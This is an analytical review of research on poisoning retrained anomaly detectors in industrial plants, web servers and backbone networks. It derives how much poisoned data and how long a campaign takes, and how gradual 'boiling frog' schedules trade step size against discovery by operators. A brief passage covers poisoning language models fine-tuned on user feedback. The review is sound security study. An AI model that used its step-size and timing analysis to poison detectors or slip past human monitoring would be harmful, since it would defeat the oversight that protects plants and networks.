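# How long data poisoning of deployed detectors lasts under drift, retraining and human monitoring

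## Why deployed detectors are retrained, and why time matters to an attacker

In data poisoning, an attacker influences the data a model learns from so that the model later makes mistakes that help the attacker. It threatens any detector that keeps learning after deployment, whether the detector monitors network traffic, screens files for malware or looks for faults and attacks in a physical plant.

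*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a water tank in a treatment plant. A sensor reports the tank's level, and a controller lets water in when the level is low. If an attacker makes the sensor report a low level while the tank is full, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. A detector that has learned the tank's normal behaviour would raise an alert at the false level. But it may stay silent if the plant has already retrained it on earlier false readings that gradually moved it towards accepting low ones. This preparation takes time, during which the plant changes and people watch it. The practical danger therefore depends on how long the poisoning takes and how long its effect lasts.

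### The plant and its detector

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, actuators and operator stations that run a physical process. Sensors measure levels, flows and pressures, and actuators, such as pumps and valves, change them. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small real-time computer, reads the sensors and commands the actuators in a continuous loop. People use other machines on the network: a supervisory workstation for programming the PLCs, a screen that shows the current state of the process, and a historian, a server that stores the readings. The detector usually runs in this part of the network and uses data that have passed through the PLC. A false value that enters at the sensor therefore reaches the PLC, the screen, the historian and the detector.

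The detectors discussed here model the physical behaviour of the plant. Many are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a short stretch of readings into a smaller representation and then reconstruct the readings from it. Engineers train the network only on normal operation, so it reconstructs normal stretches closely and unusual ones poorly. A stretch is often unusual because of how its signals combine. A low tank level may be ordinary, but it is unusual for the level to fall while the flow meter shows water coming in.

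The gap between the reconstruction and the observed value is the residual. Kravchik and colleagues take, at each moment, the largest gap across all the signals:

r = max |reconstructed value − observed value|

The detector raises an alert only when every reading of r in a detection window, for instance the last ten, is above a threshold. This spares operators an alarm at every short spike, but the detector can miss some deviations, and a higher threshold lets it miss more.

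### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion, the older line of attack, means shaping an input to pass a detector without tampering with the detector's training. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) studied a strong attacker who can alter what the detector receives without altering what the controller receives. When the detector monitored only continuous signals, the attacker could hide an attack by falsifying, on average, fewer than three of the twelve sensors.

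Evasion becomes much harder when the controller and the detector receive the same false value. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) tested a detector against an attacker limited in this way. CONCORDIA's *Anomaly detection for industrial control systems (ICS)*, a summary that members of the same group wrote for a European cybersecurity project, reports that the attacker had to give up the physical effect to escape detection. In the tank example, the attacker needs an abnormal sensor reading to cause an overflow, but the same reading has to look normal to the detector.

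Poisoning removes the conflict by changing what the detector treats as normal. Kravchik and colleagues write it as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the network weights (its learned parameters) that best reconstruct the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned data so that the resulting weights give a small error on the planned attack. The poisoned data must not raise alerts, and the retrained detector must not start raising alerts on normal operation, since sudden false alarms invite investigation.

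### Drift, and what it did to one detector

Attackers can poison a deployed detector only because engineers keep retraining it. Engineers retrain because of concept drift, which is change over time, without any attack, in the data a model receives or in what the data mean. Pumps wear, filters clog and operators change set points. Kravchik and colleagues cite an industrial boiler whose flow predictor needs retraining because the way fuel enters the boiler is not standardised.

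Their main evidence that drift can disable an attack detector comes from Zizzo and colleagues, who used the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down six-stage treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Zizzo and colleagues trained a detector on the original SWaT recording, which covers seven days of normal running and four days with attacks. They then ran it on data from the same testbed from July 2019, at least two and a half years later. The detector flagged virtually everything, and rescaling the new data did not help.

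The detector became useless because it was alarming all the time. Zizzo and colleagues then retrained it on the first two hours of the new data and reached an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.8175 on the original recording. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attack data the detector finds. When they set the thresholds without looking at any attack data, as a real plant would have to, the score was about 0.52. Retraining restored a working but clearly weaker detector, so Kravchik and colleagues are a little generous when they write that retraining addressed the problem.

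The drop in score may not be due to drift alone, and Zizzo and colleagues offer two other reasons for it. Two hours is very little data. The original recording also contains one attack that lasts almost ten hours, accounts for more than 63% of all the attack data and is among the easiest to detect, which raises the score of any detector tested on it. The test also compares only two points in time, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to know how quickly drift would remove a poison's effect. It shows that a plant can change a lot in a few years, but not whether the change came steadily or in one afternoon of maintenance.

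### Ways of retraining

Retraining means updating a deployed model with newly collected data. It can start from scratch, discarding the old weights and fitting a new model to the current training set, or it can start from the existing weights and adjust them. Adjusting the existing weights usually takes less computing but can preserve the influence of data that are no longer in the training set.

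The training window is the set of data used to train the detector. A finite window drops old data as new data arrive. If it covers four weeks, a poisoned reading leaves the training set four weeks after it entered. An infinite window keeps everything, so a poisoned reading never leaves, although its share shrinks as the archive grows. One week of poisoned data makes up a tenth of a ten-week archive but only about a fiftieth of a one-year archive. Only a finite window combined with retraining from scratch sets a date by which all the poisoned data have stopped contributing directly to the model. A short window also holds less clean data to outweigh the poison, so it can make a detector easier to poison but quicker to recover.

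Kravchik and colleagues simulated retraining that started from the originally trained model and used the new poisoned data together with the last part of the old training data. Results may not transfer between this setup and a plant that updates its detector every night from the previous night's weights.

### The attacker in the industrial studies

Kravchik and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one or several sensors and can make them report any value, which both the controller and the detector receive. The attacker cannot enter the protected network between the PLC and the control room, and so cannot carry out the kind of evasion that Zizzo and colleagues studied. Kravchik and colleagues argue that duplicate sensors offer limited protection because they are designed to guard against faults, and the same attacker can compromise all the sensors that share a location, a level of protection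 and often a supplier.

Other assumptions favor the attacker, who has seen the historical readings and knows the detector's learning algorithm, its settings and when the plant retrains it. The stated justification is that many attacks on industrial systems are state-sponsored. An attacker who did not know the retraining schedule would have to repeat the poisoning and space it more widely, which would slow the attack.

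Time matters to an attacker only if we also assume that the detector is retrained solely on data that raised no alert. The attacker then cannot start with the final attack and wait for the detector to learn it. Each stretch of poisoned data has to pass the current detector, which limits how far each retraining can shift what the detector treats as normal.

That filter would leave a detector that flags virtually all new data, as in the SWaT result, with almost nothing to learn from. A plant that uses the filter has to either retrain often enough to keep ordinary drift below the threshold or have someone admit flagged data by hand. Frequent retraining gives the attacker more chances to add poison, and manual admission replaces the filter with a person's judgement.

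### Two claims about time

In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that their algorithms, given unlimited time, could make a detector accept any target attack that the network's output range didn't rule out. They call attacks of unlimited length usually impractical, because "normal system drift and other environmental and process changes will render the poison ineffective" and because "prolonged attacks are more likely to be detected by a human operator". They then cap their algorithms at 300 iterations to simplify the presentation and limit the running time. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), the earlier conference version, gives both reasons in the same words.

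Neither claim is supported by a number or a citation. Both are given as reasons for leaving very long attacks out of the experiments, which do not test them. The artificial signals were sine waves with a fixed amount of noise, so they contained no drift that could weaken the poisoning over time. Nobody measured how long a successful poisoning survives further retraining on clean data, and no operator took part. The cap of 300 iterations also does not represent the length of a realistic attack. An iteration is a round of computation that took between 28 and 84 seconds on a rented server, so 300 of them take roughly two to seven hours, regardless of how long the plant would need to produce the corresponding readings.

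The paper's conclusions rely more heavily on these claims. The paper reports that the attacker often needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, infers that this is hard to do "without being detected or affected by natural process changes", and credits the detectors with "a certain inherent robustness". The amount of poison was measured, but the inference from that amount to robustness depends on the two untested claims.

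Both are plausible, and both combine quantities that can change independently. Campaign length is the time from the first poisoned data to the attack that data is meant to hide. Persistence is how long the poisoned behaviour remains after the attacker stops adding data. The chance of discovery is the probability that a person or monitor detects the tampering before the attack.

A poisoning sample is one manipulated stretch of data added to the training set. The number of samples gives none of the three. If one sample enters the training set at each retraining, adding four takes four days at a plant that retrains daily and four weeks at one that retrains weekly.

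The drift claim concerns how long poisoning persists, but the argument uses it to limit how long a campaign can last. That requires an extra premise, because the attacker is still adding data during a campaign and can replace what wears off. Suppose each retraining moves the detector a distance g towards the planned attack, while drift and clean data undo a fraction λ of the accumulated shift. The shift then levels off at g/λ. With g = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, it can never exceed 0.2, so an attack that needs a shift of 0.3 never succeeds. If λ is halved, the limit rises to 0.4 and the attack succeeds after 28 retrainings, compared with 15 if nothing wears off. These numbers are invented, but the limit depends on how fast the shift wears off relative to how fast the attacker adds to it, so one would have to measure both rates. Slow change in the plant might only lengthen the campaign. Drift could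 also help the attacker, since a tank that really does run lower in a dry season would move the detector part of the way towards the planned attack.

Relying on drift for protection is also odd, because drift is what forces the plant to retrain. Kravchik and colleagues built their detector so that its output could range from −1 to 1, although normal signals stayed between −0.5 and 0.5. They note that the extra range allows for both normal drift and moderate poisoning.

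The operator claim holds if every day of tampering carries the same risk of discovery. At a 1% chance per day, a 30-day campaign has a 26% chance of being discovered and a 180-day campaign an 84% chance. But an attacker who takes longer can make smaller changes each day. If the daily risk falls in proportion to the size of the daily change, the total risk stays roughly the same at any length, and if people do not notice changes below a certain size, the slow campaign is safer for the attacker. Discovery also depends on how the tampered data look. Zizzo and colleagues found that one of their evasion methods produced sensor curves that an operator could well spot on the screen, while another hid the same attack behind smoother, more believable curves.

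## How fast a detector's idea of normal can be moved

A detector that retrains only on data it has accepted can shift only a little each time, and the size of that shift determines how long a poisoning campaign has to last. The shift is hard to calculate for a neural network, but a few lines of algebra are enough for a much simpler detector.

The simple detector averages its past data into one point, the centre, and accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of it. Engineers have used this design, known as centroid anomaly detection, to monitor computer networks, wireless sensors and jet engine vibration. Nelson and Joseph worked out in 2006 how much data an attacker needs to poison it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) extends the analysis to detectors that discard old data and to attackers who supply only part of the new data. The journal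 version of the same title (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) adds further tests.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point that currently lies outside the accepted region. The attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current centre, and can add data but not change what the detector has already stored. The detector starts from clean data and learns only from points it accepts. Its radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov argue that operators usually set the radius by hand, and that a self-adjusting one would give the attacker a second parameter to poison.

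Relative displacement, D, is the distance the centre has moved towards the target, divided by the radius r. The detector accepts a target three radii from the original centre once the centre has moved two radii towards it, which is D = 2.

### Long and short memories

The most damaging point the detector will still accept lies at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. It is one radius from the centre, so adding it to an average of m existing points moves the centre by r/(m + 1). With an infinite window, m keeps growing. If the detector began with n clean points, then after i attack points

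D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

and the attacker needs at least

i = n(exp(D) − 1)

points. The effort grows exponentially with distance because each poisoned point joins the archive that the next one has to shift.

A detector with an infinite window adapts ever more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Kloft and Laskov therefore hold the number of points at n. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each update removes a copy of the current centre instead of an actual data point. A new point then always has a weight of 1/n, older data fade gradually, and every attack point moves the centre by r/n:

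D = i/n

With n = 1,000 and a target three radii from the center, the attacker needs about 6,389 points against the infinite window and 2,000 against the finite one.

A deployed detector would more likely discard its oldest point. Writing out the update shows that this case is easier to poison, though Kloft and Laskov say only that it is similar. At the start of the campaign the discarded points are clean ones from around the original centre, so each update adds a point one radius ahead of the current centre and removes one that is increasingly far behind it. D grows as (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 until poison fills the window, and after that by roughly two radii per window. Reaching the example target then takes about 1,160 points.

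| Displacement needed (n = 1,000) | Infinite window | Finite window, old data fade | Finite window, oldest point dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 406 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | about 1,160 |
| 4 | 53,598 | 4,000 | about 2,170 |

The infinite window protects well against distant targets but barely against near ones. At D = 0.1, the attacker needs five more points against it than against the fading window.

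Another rule discards the stored point most similar to the new one, which should keep the window varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, Kloft and Laskov found that D still grew linearly. It grew faster when the data had more dimensions, and with many dimensions this rule was less secure than simple fading.

If the detector learns from one averaged reading a minute, the 2,000 points in the fading-window example take about 33 hours to arrive. At one reading an hour, they take about 83 days.

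### Retraining in batches

So far the detector has updated after every point, but many plants would collect data and retrain once a night or once a week. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, include the number of retrainings, T, in the calculation. Their attacker supplies all the data, and the detector has an infinite window but no clean data to begin with. With M attack points in total,

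D ≤ T − (T − 1) × M^(−1/(T − 1))

which stays below T however large M is. Every accepted point lies within one radius of the current centre, so the average of any number of them does too. One retraining can therefore move the centre by at most one radius. A target that needs D = 2 takes at least two retrainings, even for an attacker who controls everything.

Within that limit the attacker can save data by taking longer. Solving the same inequality for M gives

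M ≥ [(T − 1)/(T − D)]^(T − 1)

To move the centre five radii, the attacker needs at least 3,125 points if there are six retrainings and 199 if there are ten. With no limit on the number of retrainings, the bound falls to about 55. Points added early make the centre harder to move later, so the attack that needs the fewest points starts small and adds more at each retraining. The counts are low because the detector started with no data. For a detector that starts with n clean points, Barreno and colleagues give the same formula as above, n(exp(D) − 1).

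### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

An attacker rarely supplies everything a detector learns from. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability v and is otherwise clean, and that old data fade as before. An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. Clean points lie, on average, at the original centre, so once the centre has moved by D, a clean point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per update is

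[v − (1 − v)D] / n

The push is constant, while the pull grows with the distance already covered. They balance at

D = v/(1 − v)

Starting from D = 0, the expected displacement after i updates is

v/(1 − v) × [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i]

The remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by about 63% every n/(1 − v) updates, which is the time constant of the process.

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore expect to move the centre by about 0.05 radii, however long the campaign lasts. With 10% the ceiling is 0.11, and with half the data it is one radius. The target at D = 2 is out of reach for anyone with less than two thirds of the data. (The sentence in which Kloft and Laskov spell out when an attack must fail has its inequality reversed. The formula is right.)

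The ceiling does not depend on the window length n, because n scales the push and the pull equally. The toy calculation in the previous section has the same form, with g = v/n and λ = (1 − v)/n, so n cancels in g/λ. A longer window only slows the approach to the ceiling. For an attacker with 5% of the data, the time constant is 1,053 updates when n = 1,000 and 10,526 when n = 10,000.

The same balance holds for the other windows. To reach 95% of the ceiling, an infinite window that began with 1,000 points takes about 22,400 updates, a fading window of 1,000 takes about 3,150, and a window that drops its oldest point takes roughly 1,000.

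If the ceiling lies beyond the target, the expected campaign length in updates, with fading data, is

i = n/(1 − v) × ln[v / (v − (1 − v)D)]

With D = 0.179 and n = 1,000, an attacker who controls half the data needs 394 updates to move the centre that far. An attacker with 20% needs about 1,570, and one with 16% needs about 3,340. Below 15.2%, the centre never moves that far on average. The argument that time protects a detector is therefore strongest against an attacker who has barely enough data, because losing a small part of that share can turn a slow attack into one that would never succeed on average.

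The ceiling applies to the average course of the attack, and the centre can move past it by chance. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. For a 5% attacker, their bound allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii when n = 1,000, and up to 0.075 when n = 100, which is more than the ceiling. An attacker who can watch the centre could wait for a favourable swing, so a very short window adds a risk beyond the average course. Kloft and Laskov's simulation used n = 100,000, where chance hardly matters, and the centre followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 updates.

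The derivation also assumes that clean data are drawn independently from a fixed distribution whose mean is the original centre, and that the detector accepts all of them however far the centre has moved. These are strong assumptions, and drift breaks the one about the mean. If the clean data shift by δ radii towards the target, the balance moves to δ + v/(1 − v), and the attacker gains that distance without extra effort. Drift away from the target lowers the balance by the same amount.

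The meaning of v also changes between a web server and a plant. A server receives requests from many people, so the attacker's share depends on how many requests the others send. Someone who controls a level sensor in a plant supplies all of its readings. While the falsification lasts, v is 1 for that signal, D = i/n applies and there is no ceiling. If the attacker falsifies the sensor for only one hour a day, v falls to about 4% and there is a ceiling of about 0.04 radii. An attacker in a plant therefore largely chooses v, within the limits of how much tampering the process and the people around it will tolerate.

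### Stopping when false alarms rise

As the centre moves, clean points on the side away from the target start to fall outside the accepted region. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up.

Each of these rejections is also a false alarm, which gives the defender a warning. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that returns to a safe earlier state when the share of clean points it rejects exceeds a limit α. In the 2010 version, Kloft and Laskov also switch off updating for a time. With this rule,

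expected D ≤ [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

When α is 0, this equals the earlier ceiling, and a small α raises it by roughly α radii. For an attacker with 5% of the data, a limit of 0.5% raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.058, while a limit of 10% raises it to 0.17. The proof no longer assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. It still assumes that clean data scatter symmetrically around the original centre along the line to the target, so that the resets do not help the attacker.

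When a detector is in service, its alerts are not labeled as true or false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate, and only then training on it. Someone still has to decide which alerts came from clean data. The experiments used a reserved set of clean requests for this, but in a plant such a set would go out of date along with the detector.

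### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the formulas on HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from a standard toolkit for security testing. An exploit is an input that makes a vulnerable program run the attacker's code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences in it.

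In the first experiment, the attacker had full control over the new data. The detector stored 250 requests and, whenever it added a new one, discarded the stored request most similar to it. The attacker got all 20 exploits accepted, using a number of poisoned requests equal to between 2% and 35% of the number stored. The attack progressed about half as fast as the formula D = i/n predicts, partly because a working request cannot be placed exactly at the best position.

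For an attacker with limited control, the distance of each exploit from the accepted region matters more. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Solving the ceiling for v gives the smallest share of traffic with which an attacker can succeed, v = D/(1 + D), where D is the exploit's distance in radii. This share ranges from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov round the range loosely to "from 5 to 20 percent" and note that supplying so much of a busy site's traffic would be expensive.

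They then simulated attacks with traffic shares above and below the predicted minimum. For the most distant exploit, with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, an attacker with 16% of the traffic succeeded and one with 14% failed. For the nearest, with a predicted minimum of 5.5%, the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. The 15.2% prediction leaves out false alarms, and allowing for a false alarm rate of 0.5% lowers it to 14.8%, which fits the results equally well.

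The 0.5% limit came from a separate test. Kloft and Laskov set the detector to reject 0.1% of clean requests, ran attacks of 10,000 updates in which the attacker controlled various shares of the traffic, and recorded the highest false alarm rate. They judged 0.5% a reasonable limit that would not keep interrupting normal learning. This limit restricts how far an attacker with little traffic can move the detector's idea of normal, but it does not stop one with more than the minimum share.

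The agreement with theory is impressive, although the conditions suited the theory. In the simulated attacks, the clean requests were drawn at random, with repeats, from a fixed pool of 500, which removed any daily rhythm or drift in the ten days of traffic. The exploits were also so close to normal traffic that an infinite window would have made little difference. At D = 0.179 and n = 1,000, an infinite window raises the number of points the attacker needs from 179 to 196.

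### A later bound for attackers who adapt

The proofs above rely on the detector being an average. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) set up bounds of the same kind for any model that updates after each new data point. They have in mind language models that developers fine-tune on feedback from users, a few of whom may be hostile. They assume that each point is poisoned with a fixed probability and that the attacker sees the model's whole history before choosing the next poisoned point.

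Let ℓ be whatever the attacker wants to maximise, such as the model's error on some target, and θ the current state of the model. The defender picks any function λ of that state and looks for the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + expected λ(next state) − λ(θ)

over all states and all permitted attack points. The attacker's long-run average of ℓ cannot exceed this value. Once the process has settled into a steady pattern, the rises and falls of λ cancel out on average and leave only ℓ.

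In the centroid detector, for example, let ℓ = D and λ = nD/(1 − v). The expected change in λ per update is then v/(1 − v) − D. Adding ℓ cancels the −D, which leaves v/(1 − v), the same bound as before.

Bose and colleagues compute their bounds only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and they leave broader kinds of model to future work. They use the bounds to choose the strength of a defence, either random noise or regularisation, which keeps pulling the model towards simpler settings. Computing a bound for a neural network would require finding a useful λ and then searching every possible setting of the weights. The framework also assumes that clean data follow one unchanging distribution, so it doesn't cover drift.

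Bose and colleagues let the attacker choose from a fixed set of points, whereas the accepted region of Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector moves with its centre. If that detector learned only from points within one radius of its original centre, the expected change per update would be (v − D)/n and the ceiling would be v. Even an attacker who supplied all the data could then never move the centre more than one radius, but the detector could not follow legitimate drift beyond that limit either.

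### What carries over to neural detectors

Kloft and Laskov show that their results also hold when the detector measures distance through a kernel, a function that compares points as if they had first been mapped into another space. The accepted region can then have a complicated shape in the original data. The formulas may overestimate what the attacker can do, because the most damaging point in the mapped space may not correspond to any real input. The proofs also require the mapping to stay fixed during retraining, so they do not apply to an autoencoder, which learns its own internal representation and changes it when retrained.

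Some of the reasoning still applies. If the plant trains only on data that raised no alert, the attacker still has to approach the target through data that the current detector accepts. Clean data in the same training set still counteract the poison wherever the two conflict, so the outcome should depend on the attacker's share of the data as well as the number of poisoned samples, and an experiment that reports only the number is incomplete.

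The limit of one radius per retraining does not apply to a neural network. The limit holds when the detector's idea of normal is an average, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the points that went into it. Training a network on one stretch of data can change its residuals on very different stretches, by an amount that the alert threshold does not control.

The ceiling is the most doubtful of all. A centroid detector has a single centre, so every move towards the target is a move away from the clean data. A more flexible model can learn to accept a new region while still accepting the old one. In the extreme case, a detector accepts anything within distance r of any stored point. An attacker can then reach a target 3r from the nearest stored point with two poisoned points, the first at r and the second at 2r. Neither the attacker's share nor the length of the window matters,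 provided the poisoned points are still in the window when the attack comes.

Autoencoders probably fall somewhere between these two detectors. Kravchik and colleagues often needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, far more than two points. This does not establish a limit on how far poisoning can move their networks, because slow but steady movement would look the same as a limit until someone ran the attack for longer.

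## Trading volume for duration: poisoning a network traffic detector over weeks

Researchers can use algebra to calculate how long a campaign against a centroid detector takes, but for more complicated detectors they have to run the attack and count the weeks. An early attempt targeted a detector for backbone networks, which carry large volumes of traffic between cities. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results in two pages, and *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented the full study and a defence.

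The attacker wants to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim, across the network without raising an alert. To prepare, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is collecting training data. The attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the volumes that the routers report.

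### How extra traffic blinds the detector

Traffic enters and leaves a backbone at sites called points of presence. All the traffic from one site to another forms a flow, which usually crosses several links. Operators can easily measure the total volume on each link, but not the separate flows inside it. The detector, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004, looks for abnormal flows using only the link totals.

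It relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Link volumes tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most of their variation. On Abilene, an American research backbone, four were enough. The detector treats those four directions as normal and splits each new measurement into a part that lies along them and a remainder. It raises an alert when

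‖(I − P)(y − μ)‖² > Q

Here y lists the link volumes, μ is their average, P keeps only the part of a vector along the normal directions, I leaves a vector unchanged, and Q is the threshold. The residual is the length of the part outside the normal directions.

A flood of size δ adds δa to y, where a has a 1 for every link on the flow's route and a 0 for every other link, so it lengthens the remainder by at most δ‖(I − P)a‖. If a lies almost entirely along the normal directions, this bound is close to zero and the detector can miss a very large flood.

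In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a thesis that covers the same study, Nelson (2010) calculated ‖(I − P)a‖ for every Abilene flow in each of 24 weeks without poisoning. The median over those weeks was above 1 for 99% of the flows, so the unpoisoned detector protected nearly all of them. The two exceptions ran between Chicago and Los Angeles, and an attacker could have hidden a flood on those two without poisoning the detector first.

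For the other flows, the attacker has to turn one of the normal directions towards a. PCA chooses its directions by variance alone, so the attacker has to make the target flow fluctuate more. PCA subtracts the average first, so a constant 10 units of chaff would add no variance. Chaff of 100 units in a tenth of the measurements has the same average but adds a variance of 900, which is why a small rise in average traffic can do so much damage.

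### One week of poisoning

Abilene had 12 points of presence and therefore 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same site. The data contain one measurement every five minutes, or 2,016 a week. The operators in the study retrain the detector every week on the previous week's data, after removing whatever it flagged.

For the one-week attack, Rubinstein and colleagues used two consecutive weeks of real traffic from August 2004, chosen because the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest floods in them. They added chaff to one flow at a time in the first week, trained the detector on that week, and then simulated a flood on every flow in every five-minute interval of the second week. This gave each experiment 290,304 tests across the network to draw on.

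In the 2008 paper, the detector's miss rate was 4% without poisoning. Chaff that raised average traffic on the flow's links by about 4% doubled that rate, and 10% extra traffic raised it to 24%. In the full study, the miss rate was 3.67% without poisoning and 28% with 10% extra traffic. The attacker saw only the traffic entering at one site. An attacker who knew the volumes on every link, including future ones, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same 10% extra traffic and eventually to more than 90%, but Rubinstein and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

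The 28% miss rate is an average over flows and times, so the detector could miss 28% of floods on every route, or nearly all floods on some routes and few on the rest. The difference matters because Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the attacker could simply try again. Three independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, but on a route where the detector misses few floods, all three might fail, and each failure raises an alert.

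Poisoning reduced the detector's false alarms along with its detections, and at 20% extra traffic the detector was little better than guessing. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard for the centroid detector, which halts learning when false alarms rise, would not have been triggered. Their detector kept a fixed radius, whereas this one recalculates its threshold from the poisoned data at each retraining.

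### Spreading the poison over several weeks

In the gradual version, the attacker starts with little chaff and adds more each week. Nelson suggests that such an attacker might be preparing for an event with a known date, such as an election. Rubinstein and colleagues call the attack Boiling Frog, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in slowly heated water. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) later borrowed the name for *Can't Boil This Frog*, a study of industrial detectors.

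Each retraining starts from scratch and uses only the past week of data, so poisoned data from three weeks ago are no longer in the training set. They still affect the current detector because they helped produce an earlier one that accepted more chaff the following week, and the detector trained on that chaff accepted more the week after.

Rubinstein and colleagues simulated four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. With 5% growth, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks. With 15% growth, it passed 70% in the same time. The slower schedules also worked but took many weeks to achieve the same result, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which republished the curves.

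Each week, the detector could reject chaff before training on it. On the three slower schedules, it consistently rejected close to 5% of the chaff. On the fastest, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the accepted chaff had distorted the detector so much that its rejection rate fell to the level of the slower schedules.

| Growth per week | Extra traffic in week 3 | First week above 18% extra | Chaff rejected by the detector |
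|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17 | about 5% throughout |
| 2% | 6% | 9 | about 5% throughout |
| 5% | 16% | 4 | about 5% throughout |
| 15% | 52% | 2 | high at first, then about 5% |

The second and third columns are calculated on the assumption that growth compounds. The table uses 18% as a mark because a one-week attack needed roughly that much extra traffic to reach a 50% miss rate.

By this arithmetic, the gradual attack saves less traffic than claimed. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a two-page summary from 2009, reports a significant reduction in chaff for a moderate increase in duration. But with 5% growth, the third week carries 16% extra traffic, not far below 18%, and the extra traffic over all three weeks totals 31% of a normal week's volume. The largest week-to-week change does fall, from 18% to about 5%. This makes the attack much less visible to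 someone who compares this week with last week, but almost as visible as before to someone who compares it with last month.

Nelson describes the schedules differently, with the amount of chaff itself growing by 1% to 15% a week. In that case the total depends on how much chaff the attacker adds in the first week, and the comparison above doesn't hold.

### No drift during the campaign

The multi-week results come from artificial traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next. They did not know whether such change was common or specific to this dataset.

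They therefore fitted a statistical model to a single week and generated as many weeks as they needed. The model gives each flow a repeating pattern, with periods from 90 minutes to seven days, and adds random noise and occasional bursts. Apart from the chaff, the model is the same every week. It also models each flow separately, so it omits much of what could make real flows vary together, such as a failure that reroutes several of them.

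Rubinstein and colleagues argue that stable traffic is an easy case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence of a flaw. They are right about the flaw, but the experiment is not evidence for or against the claim that drift wears poison off, because it removed the drift. It comes closer to showing that the detector could not work under heavy drift. On the real six-month trace, an attacker might not have needed poison in a week when the detector was already failing.

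Rubinstein and colleagues also point out that, with real traffic, the detector cannot distinguish harmless change from chaff. Huang and colleagues write that the lack of stationarity "provides ample opportunity for mischief", which is nearly the opposite of the industrial argument that change protects the detector. Ordinary faults such as routing outages can also contaminate the detector's model of normal traffic, a finding Nelson cites from *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, by Ringberg, Soule and colleagues. That paper also found PCA detectors hard to tune in practice.

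The experiment also did not measure how long the poisoning lasts. It recorded the miss rate only in the week after the last chaff, when the attacker launches the flood. Still, the design suggests that the effect would be short-lived. Once the attacker stops, the next training set contains a week of traffic without chaff, and a detector trained on it from scratch should recover. The main exception would be if the poisoned detector missed the flood and was then trained on it.

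If this is right, after three weeks of preparation the attacker has about a week to exploit the poisoned detector, unless they keep sending chaff. A longer training window would give them more time.

### Small steps or few weeks

The schedules make it possible to state the attacker's choice more exactly. To raise traffic by a total fraction G at a weekly growth rate g, the attacker needs about

ln(1 + G) / ln(1 + g)

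weeks. For small steps, halving the growth rate roughly doubles the duration. Each extra week is another opportunity for an engineer to review the traffic or change a route, whatever the size of the step. A larger step, on the other hand, is more likely to attract attention by itself.

Suppose the chance that a campaign fails in any given week is a + bg². The first term covers events that have nothing to do with the step size, and the second covers discovery because of the step. While these chances are small, the total risk is roughly

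ln(1 + G) × (a/g + bg)

which is lowest at g = √(a/b). With invented values of a = 0.005 and b = 8, the safest growth rate is 2.5% a week. For a total rise of 18%, the campaign then takes seven weeks and has a 7% chance of failing. At 1% growth it takes 17 weeks and the risk is 9%. At 5% it takes four weeks with a risk of 10%, and at 15% two weeks with a risk of 34%.

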